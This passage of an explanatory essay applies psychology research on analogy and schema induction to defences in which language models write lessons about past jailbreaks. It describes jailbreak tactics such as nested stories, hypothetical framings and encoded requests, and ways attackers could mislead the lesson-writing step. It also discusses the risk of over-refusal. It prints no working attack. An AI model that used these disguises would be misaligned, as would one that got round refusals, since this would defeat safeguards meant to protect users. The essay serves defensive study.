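Before the hint, changing the instrument lowered the solution rate about as much as changing the structure did. Once students had the hint, the instrument hardly mattered (68 percent in total for the laser, 64 for ultrasound), but the structure still did (78 against 54 percent). In the second row, 13 of 16 students eventually solved the puzzle, and 7 of those 13 had a usable story in mind but didn't use it until someone pointed to it. The groups were small and the stories differed in only one surface feature. Holyoak and Koh warn that larger surface differences might make an old case harder to use as well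 as harder to notice.

They propose that each feature a new problem shares with a stored case activates that case a little, and that the case comes to mind when its total activation passes some threshold. Surface features count towards the total just as structural ones do. On this account, an attacker who changes the topic, wording and wrapper all at once removes most of the shared features that would have brought the earlier attack to mind.

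A puzzle measures reminding only indirectly, since a person may think of an old case and reject it. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) measured reminding directly in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*. In their main experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote out any of the earlier stories that came to mind. In one of the earlier stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk offers him some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new version keeps this plot but replaces the characters with two countries. One country attacks the other with badly aimed missiles, the victim offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. Another version keeps the bird and the hunter but changes the plot. The bird gives the hunter feathers in return for his promise, and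 he later shoots her with an arrow that carries them.

Other students rated the pairs from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well one could predict one story from the other. All the pairs shared some individual events, such as an attack or a promise.

| What else the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
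| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

People rated comparisons as sound when the stories shared a plot, but students mostly failed to recall an old story unless it also shared characters with the new one. Plot had some effect in another experiment, where students recalled 44 percent of the old stories when only the plot matched and 25 percent when neither matched. Shared characters were still more effective, with 78 percent recalled.

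To check whether the students had simply forgotten the plots, Gentner and colleagues had another 27 students read the stories and, a week later, choose which of two new stories better matched an old one. The students picked the one with the right plot 82 percent of the time when both new stories had the right sort of characters, but only 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing, when neither did. They had stored the plots but couldn't retrieve them without familiar characters. A collection of jailbreak lessons could have the same fault if every lesson explained its attack well but could be retrieved only when a new attack looked like the old one.

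### The dispute over reminding

Critics have objected that memorizing dozens of inconsequential stories is unlike ordinary thinking. The entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments by Blanchette and Dunbar in which people produced many more analogies when they had to argue for something than when they had a memory task. But those people may have made up their analogies on the spot instead of remembering them. To rule this out, Trench and Minervino used popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They described a situation with the same structure as one in a film and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film. When it didn't, 30 percent did, so surface similarity still made a large difference, though some people used the film without it.

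A more radical objection is that the "surface" matches in the older experiments also shared some structure, which would explain why people recalled them so well. In three story-recall experiments, reported in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020) found that people recalled stories with only structural similarity better than stories with only surface similarity. According to the University of Geneva's *The hidden depth of memory*, people rely on surface clues only when they don't know enough to use anything else.

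Other researchers have since got the opposite result. *A new experimental paradigm for an old problem* describes a method that gives both kinds of match an equal chance and distinguishes remembered analogies from invented ones. People retrieved the surface matches far more often. In *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, Minervino addressed the complaint about hidden structure by using surface matches that had none. When these shared characters and events with the new story, people still retrieved them more often than the structural matches, though not in every condition. The task seems to matter too. Rivas and Trench found that when people were generating hypotheses, which makes them think about a situation for longer, a competing surface match in memory didn't make the structural one harder to retrieve.

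Studies of people working in a field they know, several of which Gentner and colleagues cite, are easier to reconcile with the older results. Novick found that expert mathematics students were more likely than novices to recall an earlier problem with the same structure, and quicker to reject a misleading one when they recalled it. Faries and Reiser taught people the programming language LISP in several intensive sessions, after which they could retrieve structurally similar problems even when a superficially similar one competed. In an experiment with proverbs, people retrieved more by structure if they had written out what each proverb meant than if they had only read it or rated how clever it was.

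Surface-driven reminding is therefore better seen as dependent on conditions than as a fixed property of memory. Sander, one of the critics, has since led a review of about a hundred studies. AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*, a press release about the review, describes the result as a model of when memory favours each kind of cue. Hardly anyone disputes that surface similarity helps, or that knowledge makes people less dependent on it. The proverb experiment is the most encouraging for written lessons, because a good lesson requires writing down what a case means.

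### How programs find a stored lesson

Gentner and colleagues also built a computer model of reminding, which they called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". It first reduces every story to a list of how often each concept occurs in it. It then scores each stored story m against the new story p by multiplying the counts for each concept and adding up the products:

score(p, m) = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

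The highest-scoring story, and any within 10 percent of it, go on to a slower comparison that lines the stories up part by part and checks who does what to whom and what causes what. The counts don't include that information, so a hunter shooting a hawk and a hawk shooting a hunter have the same counts. The slower comparison can tell them apart, but it is run only on stories that passed the counting step. In one run with nine new stories, six of the nine surface matches and three of the nine structural matches passed the counting step. Four of those six surface matches and one of those three structural matches also passed the slower comparison.

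Many memory systems for language models search in much the same way as the counting step. They use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program computes a vector for every stored lesson in advance. When a request q arrives, it computes a vector for the request and compares it with each lesson m:

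similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The more closely the two vectors' directions match, the higher the score, and the program puts the few highest-scoring lessons into the model's input.

Embeddings are much better than counts. They can match "doctor" with "physician", and word order affects them. But each text still becomes a single vector, and comparing two vectors gives a single number, without checking which part of one text corresponds to which part of the other. A text's topic usually runs through all of it, while the relation that makes an attack work may take up a single clause. Suppose a store holds two lessons, one about instructions disguised as fiction, written after the network break-in, and one about handling questions on toxic chemicals. A hypothetical scenario about poison will probably score higher with the chemicals lesson, although the fiction lesson describes the trick.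 Leaving the topic out of the lesson doesn't entirely solve this, because the topic is still in the request. The program could search by a label for the type of attack instead, but then something has to assign the right label.

People can often reasonably rely on surface similarity to find a relevant past case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that things that look alike in everyday life also tend to work alike, so a past case that looks similar is often useful. But an attacker has a strong incentive to make a jailbreak look different from past ones that work the same way.

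### Agents choosing among stored skills

The best measurements of these steps in language models come from work on skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, such as analysing a certain kind of data. People write most skills, but an agent has to find, choose and apply them much as it would lessons it wrote itself. Usually, the software that runs the agent puts only the name and a short description of each installed skill into the model's input. The model decides from the description whether to open the full text.

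Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and tested three models on 84 tasks, with three attempts at each. Every task also came with skills that people had written especially for it, some of which nearly give the solution away. For a task about finding the days on which rivers flooded, they specify where to download the water levels and the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days. Liu and colleagues then made these skills progressively harder to get at. The figures are the percentages of attempts that succeeded:

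| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with orders to open them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| The same skills, opened only if the agent chose to | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| A search of the whole collection, with the task's own skills in it | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| A search of the collection without them | 38.4 | 19.7 |
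| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

The skills raised Claude's score by 20 percentage points when it was told to open them. That gain shrank by 4 points when Claude could choose whether to open them, and by another 8 when distracting skills were added. Claude opened all of the task's own skills in 49 percent of its attempts when it had only those to choose from, and in 31 percent when there were others. The 4-point drop amounts to about 11 attempts out of 252, so some of it could be chance. The total drop of 12 points with distractors is harder to attribute to chance. Qwen's score fell by almost 10 points when it had to choose for itself, but it was slightly higher with distractors than without them, which gives some idea of how noisy these figures are.

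The third model, Kimi K2.5, succeeded in 38.9 percent of attempts when it chose skills for itself and 38.5 percent when told to use them, so models do not always do worse when they choose for themselves. Kimi may have been more inclined to look, since it opened at least one skill in 86 percent of its attempts, compared with 62 percent for Claude. But each model ran in different agent software, which Liu and colleagues think strongly influences how often an agent opens a skill.

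They also measured how often a search found the right skills. A single embedding search with the task description as the query put 47 percent of them in its top five results. When Claude could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, it found 63 percent with the same embeddings. With keyword search, Claude found only 27 percent, so embeddings clearly pick up more than shared words. But the right skill nearly always has the same subject as its task, so these figures don't measure how well an embedding search would find a lesson that shares only its structure with the new case, as it would have to for a disguised jailbreak.

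Letting the agent adapt the skills it found also sometimes helped. In one variant, the agent attempted the task, judged which of those skills were useful, and combined them into a new one before starting again. Claude's success rate rose from 40.1 to 48.2 percent when the collection included the task's own skills, but didn't improve when they were missing. Kimi's rate fell from 33.5 to 26.7 percent even when they were included. To use this method, a model under attack would have to draft an answer to the suspicious request where the user can't see it.

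*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of how much agents lose by having to choose skills themselves. Every task runs with no skills, with the right skills selected by a person, and with a whole library installed. The difference in performance between the last two conditions measures this loss. All eleven models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, run in all four kinds of agent software, which would show whether a difference like Kimi's comes from the model or the software. Memory of earlier successes is normally off, because an agent that remembers how it solved a task may not need the skill. The benchmark has only four tasks so far, all in materials science and biology, and Dong and colleagues have not yet published results.

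### When every lesson is already in the prompt

A system with few lessons, such as Reflexion, can skip the search and show the model all of them every time. The model still has to recognize which lesson applies, if any does, much like the students who read about the general while working on the tumour puzzle.

The closest evidence from language models is the condition in which Claude chose among the task's own skills. It saw their descriptions on every attempt but left at least one skill unopened about half of the time. It may not have needed all of them, but its higher success rate when it was ordered to open them suggests that it skipped some that would have helped. Claude had only descriptions to choose from, though, while a jailbreak lesson of two or three sentences can be included in the prompt in full. Hu and Hooi put the rules in the input as reminders, but we can't tell from their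 attack success rates whether the model failed to notice that a rule applied or noticed and complied with the attack anyway.

We might also expect a model to do better than the students, because a prompt that contains lessons normally comes with an instruction to use them, which works as a permanent hint. But this hint is weaker than the one in the experiments. Gick and Holyoak told their students that one of three stories might help with the problem in front of them. A permanent instruction can indicate only that the lessons apply to some requests, and most requests that a chatbot receives are harmless. To give the stronger hint, the system would first have to identify the request as an attack and find the lesson that applies, which would leave the model little to notice.

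A model could instead compare each request with every lesson before answering. Gick and Holyoak suspect that the students with the hint did something like this. They doubt that it would work for everything a person remembers, but it is feasible for a few dozen lessons. However, a model told to look for a match may find one that isn't there. In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, ten students read a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The equivalent for the doctor is to cut through to the tumour, although the puzzle says that operating is impossible. Eight of the ten suggested such an operation, compared with 43 percent of the other students. They could mention ideas they later rejected, so not all of them were fooled. A chatbot that made this mistake with a lesson about nested stories would refuse harmless requests, such as one for a story in which the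 grandmother explains how to bake bread.

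## Drawing a principle from one case or from several

If students missed the link between the general and the tumour because they remembered the story in too much detail, a more abstract version might be easier to recall. Psychologists call such a version a schema. It describes a type of problem and its solution without the details of any one case. Gray and Holyoak give a schema that fits both the general and the doctor: roughly, when one large force can't safely reach an object in the middle of something, several small forces can converge on it instead. Working out a schema from examples is called schema induction. A lesson about why a jailbreak worked is also a schema, which the model has to induce from one or more attacks.

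### One story

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get people to form the schema from a single story. They asked some readers to summarize the story. They told others the principle behind the general's success: if you need a large force but can't apply it directly, many smaller forces arriving together from different directions may work. They also tried showing a diagram of arrows converging on a point. Everyone then attempted the tumour puzzle, first without a hint and then with one, and none of the three methods helped much.

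*Visual representation in analogical problem solving* (Beveridge and Parkins, 1987) reports the results for the diagram. Of the people who saw only the diagram, 7 percent solved the puzzle before the hint and 60 percent after it. The diagram therefore gave many of them what they needed, but they didn't connect it with the puzzle until they got the hint. Adding the diagram to the story didn't help either. Before the hint, 23 percent of people with both solved the puzzle, compared with 40 percent of people with the story alone. Gick and Holyoak suggested that the diagram meant nothing to people by itself, and that people who saw it with the story took the arrows for roads.

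A model that writes a lesson after one jailbreak is in a similar position to these readers. It has a single case, which it can summarize or try to turn into a principle. The readers who got the principle in words had an easier task, because they didn't have to find it themselves. Yet Needham and Begg (1991) describe these readers as rarely applying it to the tumour unprompted. They may have understood "a large force" to mean an army, just as others saw roads in the arrows. A model could likewise write a correct general lesson and later apply it only to stories.

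Beveridge and Parkins objected that the diagram was at fault. It showed forces coming from several directions, but not that weak forces add up where they meet. They made a display that showed both, using six transparent blue strips, fanned out so that they were pale at the ends and dark where they overlapped. They tested it on children aged 10 and 11, counting only those who could recall the main points of what they had seen or read. Of these, 32 percent solved a simplified version of the puzzle after seeing the strips and 14 percent after reading a story about putting out an oil fire. None of the 29 children in a control group solved it. The recall questions came just before the puzzle and acted as a hint, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether children would notice the connection on their own. But it suggests that one case can teach more if its description includes every part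 of the solution. A jailbreak lesson is incomplete in the same way as the diagram if it mentions the jailbreak's story but not that a reader could follow the instructions in it.

### Two stories

In the second part of their study, Gick and Holyoak gave people two stories with the same solution. One was about the general. In the other, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having people stand around it in a circle and throw their buckets of water all at once. The readers, who believed the study was about story comprehension, summarized each story and then described how the two were alike. Many included a principle in their descriptions, though nobody had asked for one. People who had read two stories solved the tumour puzzle more often than people who had read one, both before the hint and in total.

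Gick and Holyoak graded each description as good, intermediate or poor, according to how much of the solution it contained: that the forces are small, that they converge, and that they act at the same time. People who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve the puzzle, with or without the hint. This doesn't prove that writing a better description helped, because careful students may both write better descriptions and solve more puzzles.

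A further experiment is more convincing because Gick and Holyoak controlled which materials people received. They gave 143 students both stories and, for about half of them, added the statement of the principle to the end of each story. Before any hint, 62 percent of the students with the principle solved the puzzle, compared with 40 percent of the others. The same statement had done little for people with one story. Diagrams also became useful once people had two stories. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one replication, which succeeded. In that student project, which recruited 175 people online, 39 percent of those given the principle solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 14 percent of the others.

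People therefore seem to need more than one example to understand how broadly a general statement applies. This is a reason to store each lesson in a memory of jailbreaks with two dissimilar attacks that it explains, even though the examples take up more space than the lesson.

### Comparing the stories, and a change of setting

People in Gick and Holyoak's experiments always compared the two stories, so the benefit might have come just from reading a second one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) separated the effect of reading from that of comparing in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*. They gave 77 students either two matching stories or one matching and one unrelated story, and asked only some of them to describe the similarities.

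| Stories | Task | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching | Compare them | 47% | 68% |
| Two matching | No comparison | 16% | 74% |
| One matching, one unrelated | Compare them | 16% | 53% |
| One matching, one unrelated | No comparison | 25% | 30% |

Among students who had two matching stories, those who compared them did much better before the hint than those who didn't (9 students of 19 against 3). After the hint, the students who hadn't compared the stories could use them just as well, and the two groups did equally well in total. So comparison mainly helped people notice that the stories applied, which is also the harder part for a model facing a disguised attack.

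The advantage disappeared when Catrambone and Holyoak separated the stories from the puzzle. In their next experiment, 97 students read two stories and then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study. Some got the puzzle straight afterwards and others a week later, in a different room. Before the hint, between 6 and 11 percent solved it, whether or not they had compared the stories, which is no better than people do without any story. With the hint, the total rose to 65 percent after half an hour and 42 percent after a week, so most of the first group still remembered enough to solve it. Because unprompted solutions were almost as rare after half an hour as after a week, Catrambone and Holyoak attribute the drop more to the change of setting than to the passage of time. Needham and Begg mention an earlier study by Spencer and Weisberg in which two stories also failed to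 produce unprompted solutions when a new experimenter handed out the puzzle, printed in a different ink and typeface. The change is bigger for a model applying a jailbreak lesson, since the next attack will come in another conversation, after any number of ordinary requests.

Catrambone and Holyoak then tried to restore the effect, first by rewording the puzzle to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once", a feature it shares with both stories. Among students who had compared the stories, the new wording helped mainly those who had written down at least one part of the solution. Of these, 6 of 15 solved the puzzle unprompted, compared with 1 of 18 whose descriptions had missed the solution.

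Many descriptions had left out the solution because students wrote about other things the stories shared, such as a hero who saves the day. In a fourth experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak used questions to guide the comparison. One set asked how the two stories' goals, obstacles and methods were alike. A more detailed set asked students to write a new sentence about the obstacle, replacing "the fortress" and "the fire" with something more general, and to explain why it mattered that everyone arrived together. Students who got the detailed questions also worked on a third problem, how to light a model of the *Titanic* in a dark aquarium without disturbing the fish. (The answer is to aim several dim lamps at the ship.) Without prompting, 53 percent of these students solved the reworded puzzle, compared with 18 percent for the original wording.

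The results for students who got the less detailed questions are more relevant to written lessons. After answering, these students read ideal answers that contained all three parts of the solution, then had to reproduce those answers from memory. They had in effect memorized a correct lesson, yet only 10 percent used it unprompted, whichever version of the puzzle they got.

In the last experiment, 23 students got the detailed questions and all three cases, then the reworded puzzle, this time a week later and in the middle of another study. Seventeen of them (74 percent) solved it before the hint. Students who had solved the aquarium problem themselves did not clearly do better or worse than those who had read it as a story with the solution included. No group had the detailed questions without the third case, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. In an unpublished experiment,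 the aquarium problem produced few unprompted solutions when it was the only story, so it isn't unusually helpful in itself.

### How large the benefit is

All of these experiments used one puzzle. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 57 experiments from laboratories and classrooms, which together made 336 tests of what people learned by comparing cases. The control groups studied cases one after another, studied a single case, or had ordinary teaching, among other things. The average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.56. Here d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a group:

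d = (average with comparison − average without) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means that the average person who compared cases did better than about 69 percent of those who didn't. That is a useful gain, but many people who compare cases will still miss the principle.

Alfieri and colleagues also checked 15 features of the experiments and found four that were reliably associated with the size of the benefit. People learned more when they looked for similarities, when they received the principle after comparing, when the material was perceptual, and when the test came immediately. The finding about principles fits Gick and Holyoak's result, and the one about timing fits Catrambone and Holyoak's. Because the experiments also differed in other ways, these findings are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

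### Why a second case helps

A single case doesn't show which details are incidental, because all of them are present when the solution works. The general defeats a dictator by dividing his army and sending the soldiers along roads. A reader who knows nothing else about such problems can't tell from the story alone that the solution depends on dividing the force but not on using soldiers.

A second case makes this possible if the reader matches the parts of the two stories by role. The army corresponds to the water and the fortress to the fire. In both stories, a large force would work but can't arrive from one direction, and many small ones converge instead. Details that differ between the stories can't be essential, because the solution worked with both versions. The reader can therefore replace the soldiers and water with "a force", and the fortress and fire with "a target". Gentner (2025),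 in *Analogy*, adds that the cases' shared structure becomes more salient, and that people may retain it as a schema, especially if they have a name for it.

Drawing a principle from several cases works best when the cases look different. Alfieri and colleagues discuss an experiment in which children saw a bicycle and a tricycle and had to choose another thing of the same kind. The intended answer was a skateboard, because all three are for getting around. But a bicycle and a tricycle also share round shapes and metal frames, so a child might have picked a pair of glasses. Showing the children a bicycle and a rowing boat instead would have ruled out the glasses.

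The tumour experiments support this point less than one would expect. In their experiment with the half-hour questionnaire, Catrambone and Holyoak gave some students two military stories, some two firefighting stories and some one of each, and the combination made no difference. But hardly anyone in that experiment solved the puzzle unprompted, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

### Two jailbreaks side by side

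The same procedure can be applied to jailbreaks. Take the nested story about breaking into a network and the hypothetical scenario about making a poison, and suppose that both have succeeded:

| Part of the attack | Nested story | Hypothetical scenario | After comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Network break-in | Poison | Some harmful activity |
| Format | Characters telling stories | A question about an imagined situation | Some frame around the request |
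| What the instructions pass for | A character's speech | Speculation | Something other than instructions |
| What a reader could do with the answer | Break into a network | Make the poison | Carry out the harmful activity |

A lesson drawn from the nested story alone could be about its topic, its wrapper or its disguise, but only the lesson about the disguise also covers the scenario.

A second case can rule out most of the possible explanations for why the first attack worked. As a rough illustration, suppose a model lists ten features of the first attack, and any combination of them might be the reason it worked. That leaves 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible explanations. If the second attack shares three of those features and worked for the same reason, only 2³ − 1 = 7 remain. A third attack that worked for the same reason and shares two of the three would leave 3.

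Catrambone and Holyoak's detailed questions could be adapted for the model that writes the lesson. The model might first write that the break-in instructions got through as a character's speech and the poison instructions as speculation. It would then state what the two cases have in common in general terms, such as "harmful instructions got through because they were presented as something else". Without directions like these, it may choose a similarity that doesn't explain why the attacks worked. Both attacks might be long, polite and in English, for example, and comparing them can't rule out incidental features they share.

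Two attacks also can't show how far the lesson should extend. "Refuse requests about imaginary events" fits both, but it would also block the grandmother's nested story about baking bread. To rule out that lesson, the model needs an example of a harmless request in a similar frame. Such examples made a large difference in the training experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale*.

The comparison also depends on both attacks having worked for the same reason. A nested story and a request in Base64 may exploit different weaknesses, and comparing them would then discard the real explanation of each and leave an uninformative lesson, perhaps that both requests were unusual. In Catrambone and Holyoak's first experiment, every student who compared a matching story with an unrelated one wrote a poor description. Those researchers knew which stories matched, but a defence has to choose the pairs itself.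 If it chooses by similarity of text, as many memory systems do, it will tend to pair one nested story with another. Comparing those two removes the topic from the lesson but keeps the story format. If the stored attacks come from a narrow stream, there may be no better pair to compare, which raises the risk of overfitting.

Comparing cases might also help with finding old ones. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) argue in *Reviving inert knowledge* that the abstraction people get from an analogy helps them retrieve past events with the same relations. If this carried over to models, a model that had just compared two attacks could use that abstraction to search its stored episodes for others that work the same way, including some it misunderstood when it recorded them.

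### Where the parallel breaks down

Many of the groups in the tumour experiments had fewer than 20 students, and the best result after a week comes from only 23 people in all. The meta-analysis makes it unlikely that the benefit of comparison is due to chance, but it doesn't show whether three cases and detailed questions would work as well on other problems.

Wrong answers to the puzzle also carried no penalty. Catrambone and Holyoak asked students to list as many solutions as they could, practical or not, and counted a student as successful if the right one was among them. A student who applied the general's trick to everything would have done very well. These experiments therefore don't measure overuse of the trick, which in a chatbot would be over-refusal.

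The biggest difference is that nobody was trying to defeat the students. The tumour puzzle was hard to connect with the stories because it came from another subject, but it didn't change in response to what the students had learned. An attacker who meets a refusal can change the wording, the wrapper or the tactic and try again. Attackers could also exploit the comparison by sending a series of jailbreaks that all contain the same irrelevant phrase. A model comparing them might include the phrase in its lesson, and the attackers could then leave the phrase out of later attempts.

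## Whether a language model is in the position of a novice or an expert

The students in the tumour experiments had little or no experience with problems of that kind. People who know a field well are better at looking past a problem's surface details, so how relevant those experiments are to jailbreak lessons depends on whether a language model is more like a novice or an expert. A model could be considered an expert, because its training text probably includes more about jailbreaks than most people will ever read.

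### How novices and experts sort problems

The classic study of this difference is Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981). Eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. The two groups made about the same number of piles but sorted the problems differently. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two problems about blocks on a slope. Six of the eight PhD students paired two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved with conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied.

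Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of them differed only in the final question, but required different laws. A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 by the law the researchers intended. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them by their objects and wording. One of his piles had an expert-sounding label, "Conservation of Energy", but he had put two problems in it because their text mentioned energy, when solving them required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student fell between the two, grouping problems by law but splitting the force problems into three piles according to their objects. Each of these results comes from one person, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure it.

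A model could write lessons like those of the fourth-year student. It might have separate lessons about instructions disguised as a story, a film script and a hypothetical scenario. Each would identify the right tactic, but none would cover a disguise the model hadn't seen.

Experts seem to pay attention to much the same words in a problem as novices do, but they infer different things from them. When eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the graduate students mostly circled a subset of the words that the novices did. Two physicists explained their choice of approach by features they had to infer from the text, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces, while two novices pointed to friction, gravity and springs. In the nested-story jailbreak, the model also has to infer that a reader could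 follow the instructions, since nothing in the request states it.

In *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, Chi and VanLehn (2012) propose that experts find the deep structure by combining surface features and then noticing how the combinations relate to each other. They call this hypothesis speculative. If it is right, a lesson stripped of every surface detail would leave out the clues a model needs to recognize the next attack. A better lesson would explain how to get from the clues to the structure, for example by taking the characters out of a story and checking whether working instructions remain.

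The line between novices and experts is less sharp than the 1981 study suggests. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found a wide range of ability among them. In *Problem Representation in Experts and Novices*, novices comparing arithmetic equations could attend to a mathematical principle when nothing else varied, but they failed to transfer what they had noticed. When surface features such as the digits competed with the principle, they tended to go by the surface features.

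### What expertise does for transfer

Sorting problems well is a different skill from applying an old solution to a new problem. Novick tested the second skill in 1988 by having people study mathematics problems that either shared the structure of a later problem or only looked like it. Experts did better than novices, but Gentner and colleagues note that even the experts often recalled a misleading problem at first. *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy* (Novick and Holyoak, 1991) cites Novick's earlier work as evidence that students with higher scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, transfer solutions more often without a hint. At least part of these students' advantage comes from recalling the right problem.

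The 1991 experiments isolate a further difficulty. Students learned how to solve a problem about a couple buying plants for a garden. The number of plants leaves 2 over when divided by 10, 4 or 5, and nothing over when divided by 6. The smallest number divisible by 10, 4 and 5 is 20, so the candidates are

20 + 2 = 22, 40 + 2 = 42, 60 + 2 = 62, …

and 42 is the first that 6 divides exactly. The students then had to find the size of a marching band with between 45 and 200 members. That number leaves 1 over when divided by 12, 8 or 3, and nothing over when divided by 5. The same method gives multiples of 24 plus 1, and the answer is 6 × 24 + 1 = 145.

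Novick and Holyoak told some students which earlier problem to use and others which ideas or numbers in the two problems corresponded. Even students who had the correspondences right often failed to adapt the method to the new problem. A model may similarly retrieve a jailbreak lesson about instructions disguised as fiction and match the fiction to a hypothetical scenario in a new request, but still not work out which part of its answer to withhold.

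Novick and Holyoak also gave students a general test of analogical reasoning. Scores on it didn't predict transfer between the mathematics problems, but mathematical expertise did. This suggests that a language model could do well on general analogy tests and still be poor at applying lessons about jailbreaks.

### Learning to spot phishing

The closest human parallel to learning from jailbreaks may be learning to spot phishing emails. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short training page to anyone who clicks, so the employee gets a lesson immediately after a failure, much as a jailbroken model does. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization, using ten fake campaigns over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points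 less often than untrained ones. However, most people spent very little time on the training page, so the result is weak evidence about whether a properly learned lesson would transfer.

Security experts detect phishing differently. For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. They usually began by reading the email as a normal message and trying to fit it into what was going on in their lives. As they read, they noticed small things that seemed off. They looked for technical proof only after some feature, usually a link they were supposed to click, made them think of phishing.

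Because the interviews covered only successes, they don't show how often this process fails. But they suggest that experts rely on knowing both past scams and what an ordinary email would be like. A chatbot often has much less to compare a message with. It may know nothing about the person writing, and many people have innocent reasons to ask for a story or a piece of code.

### The argument from people to models

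The case for expecting self-written lessons to be superficial can be set out as follows:

1. People who learn from one case tend to bind the solution to the surface of that case.
2. A model that writes lessons about jailbreaks learns from one failure at a time.
3. Models abstract from cases and recognize them much as people do.
4. Therefore, the model's lessons will be bound to the surface of the attacks it has seen.

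The experiments on reminding and on single stories support the claim about people, but mainly for novices. The argument therefore works only if models are like novices.

The claim about learning from one failure at a time fits Reflexion and the defence by Hu and Hooi, but not ExpeL, which draws its insights from a collection of attempts. Even a model that writes one lesson per failure also has whatever its training taught it about stories, deception and published attacks, whereas a student reading about the general had probably never seen another problem of that type. The model could use this knowledge to supply the second case that the student lacked.

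The weakest step is the claim that models abstract and recognize cases much as people do. Abstracting and recognizing are different abilities, and a model might have either without the other. For example, it might write an excellent lesson and then fail to notice when it applies.

### Analogies in language models

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, with people on several kinds of analogy problems. GPT-3 matched or beat college students on patterns of digits and letters, and did about as well as people on most sets of word analogies. It did worse than students at choosing which of two new stories was analogous to an earlier one, a task that used stories from Gentner and colleagues' experiments. When the new stories had different characters from the old one, GPT-3 was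 not significantly better than guessing. GPT-4 did better in an early check.

Webb and colleagues also tried the tumour puzzle informally. Given the puzzle alone, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When it was given the general's story first, it suggested the correct solution, which is to use several weak rays. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the general's, it suggested the injection again, and it produced the correct solution only after a prompt to consider the earlier stories. Gick and Holyoak's students showed the same pattern. The puzzle and its solution are famous and were very likely in GPT-3's training text, but evidently that wasn't enough for GPT-3 to produce the solution when needed.

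In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell questioned how robust these abilities were. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that GPT-4 chose the right story 89 percent of the time when that story came first but only 61 percent when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. When Lewis and Mitchell paraphrased the right story so that it looked less like the original, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent and people's from 78 to 70, so both were relying partly on surface similarity, GPT-4 more than people.

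*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) tested models and people on new puzzles that the models were unlikely to have seen. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to work out what goes with "oval" (c c). The best models did as well as people overall, but changing the order of the lines or adding an irrelevant one affected the models more than people. That could matter for a memory of lessons, since a search will often return irrelevant lessons along with the useful one.

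Inani and colleagues ran their own test with 18 of the story problems, asking each model 100 times per problem and putting the right answer first in half of the trials. In one problem, a teacher burns down the principal's office in revenge for being refused a raise. The right match is a sailor who blows up the captain's cabin after being refused leave. In the wrong match, the sailor tries to blow up the cabin out of impatience, and the captain refuses the crew leave afterwards. Both versions have the same characters and nearly the same events, but only one has revenge as the motive. In a second condition, each model first wrote hints for itself about the stories and then chose:

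| | Correct without hints | Correct with self-written hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
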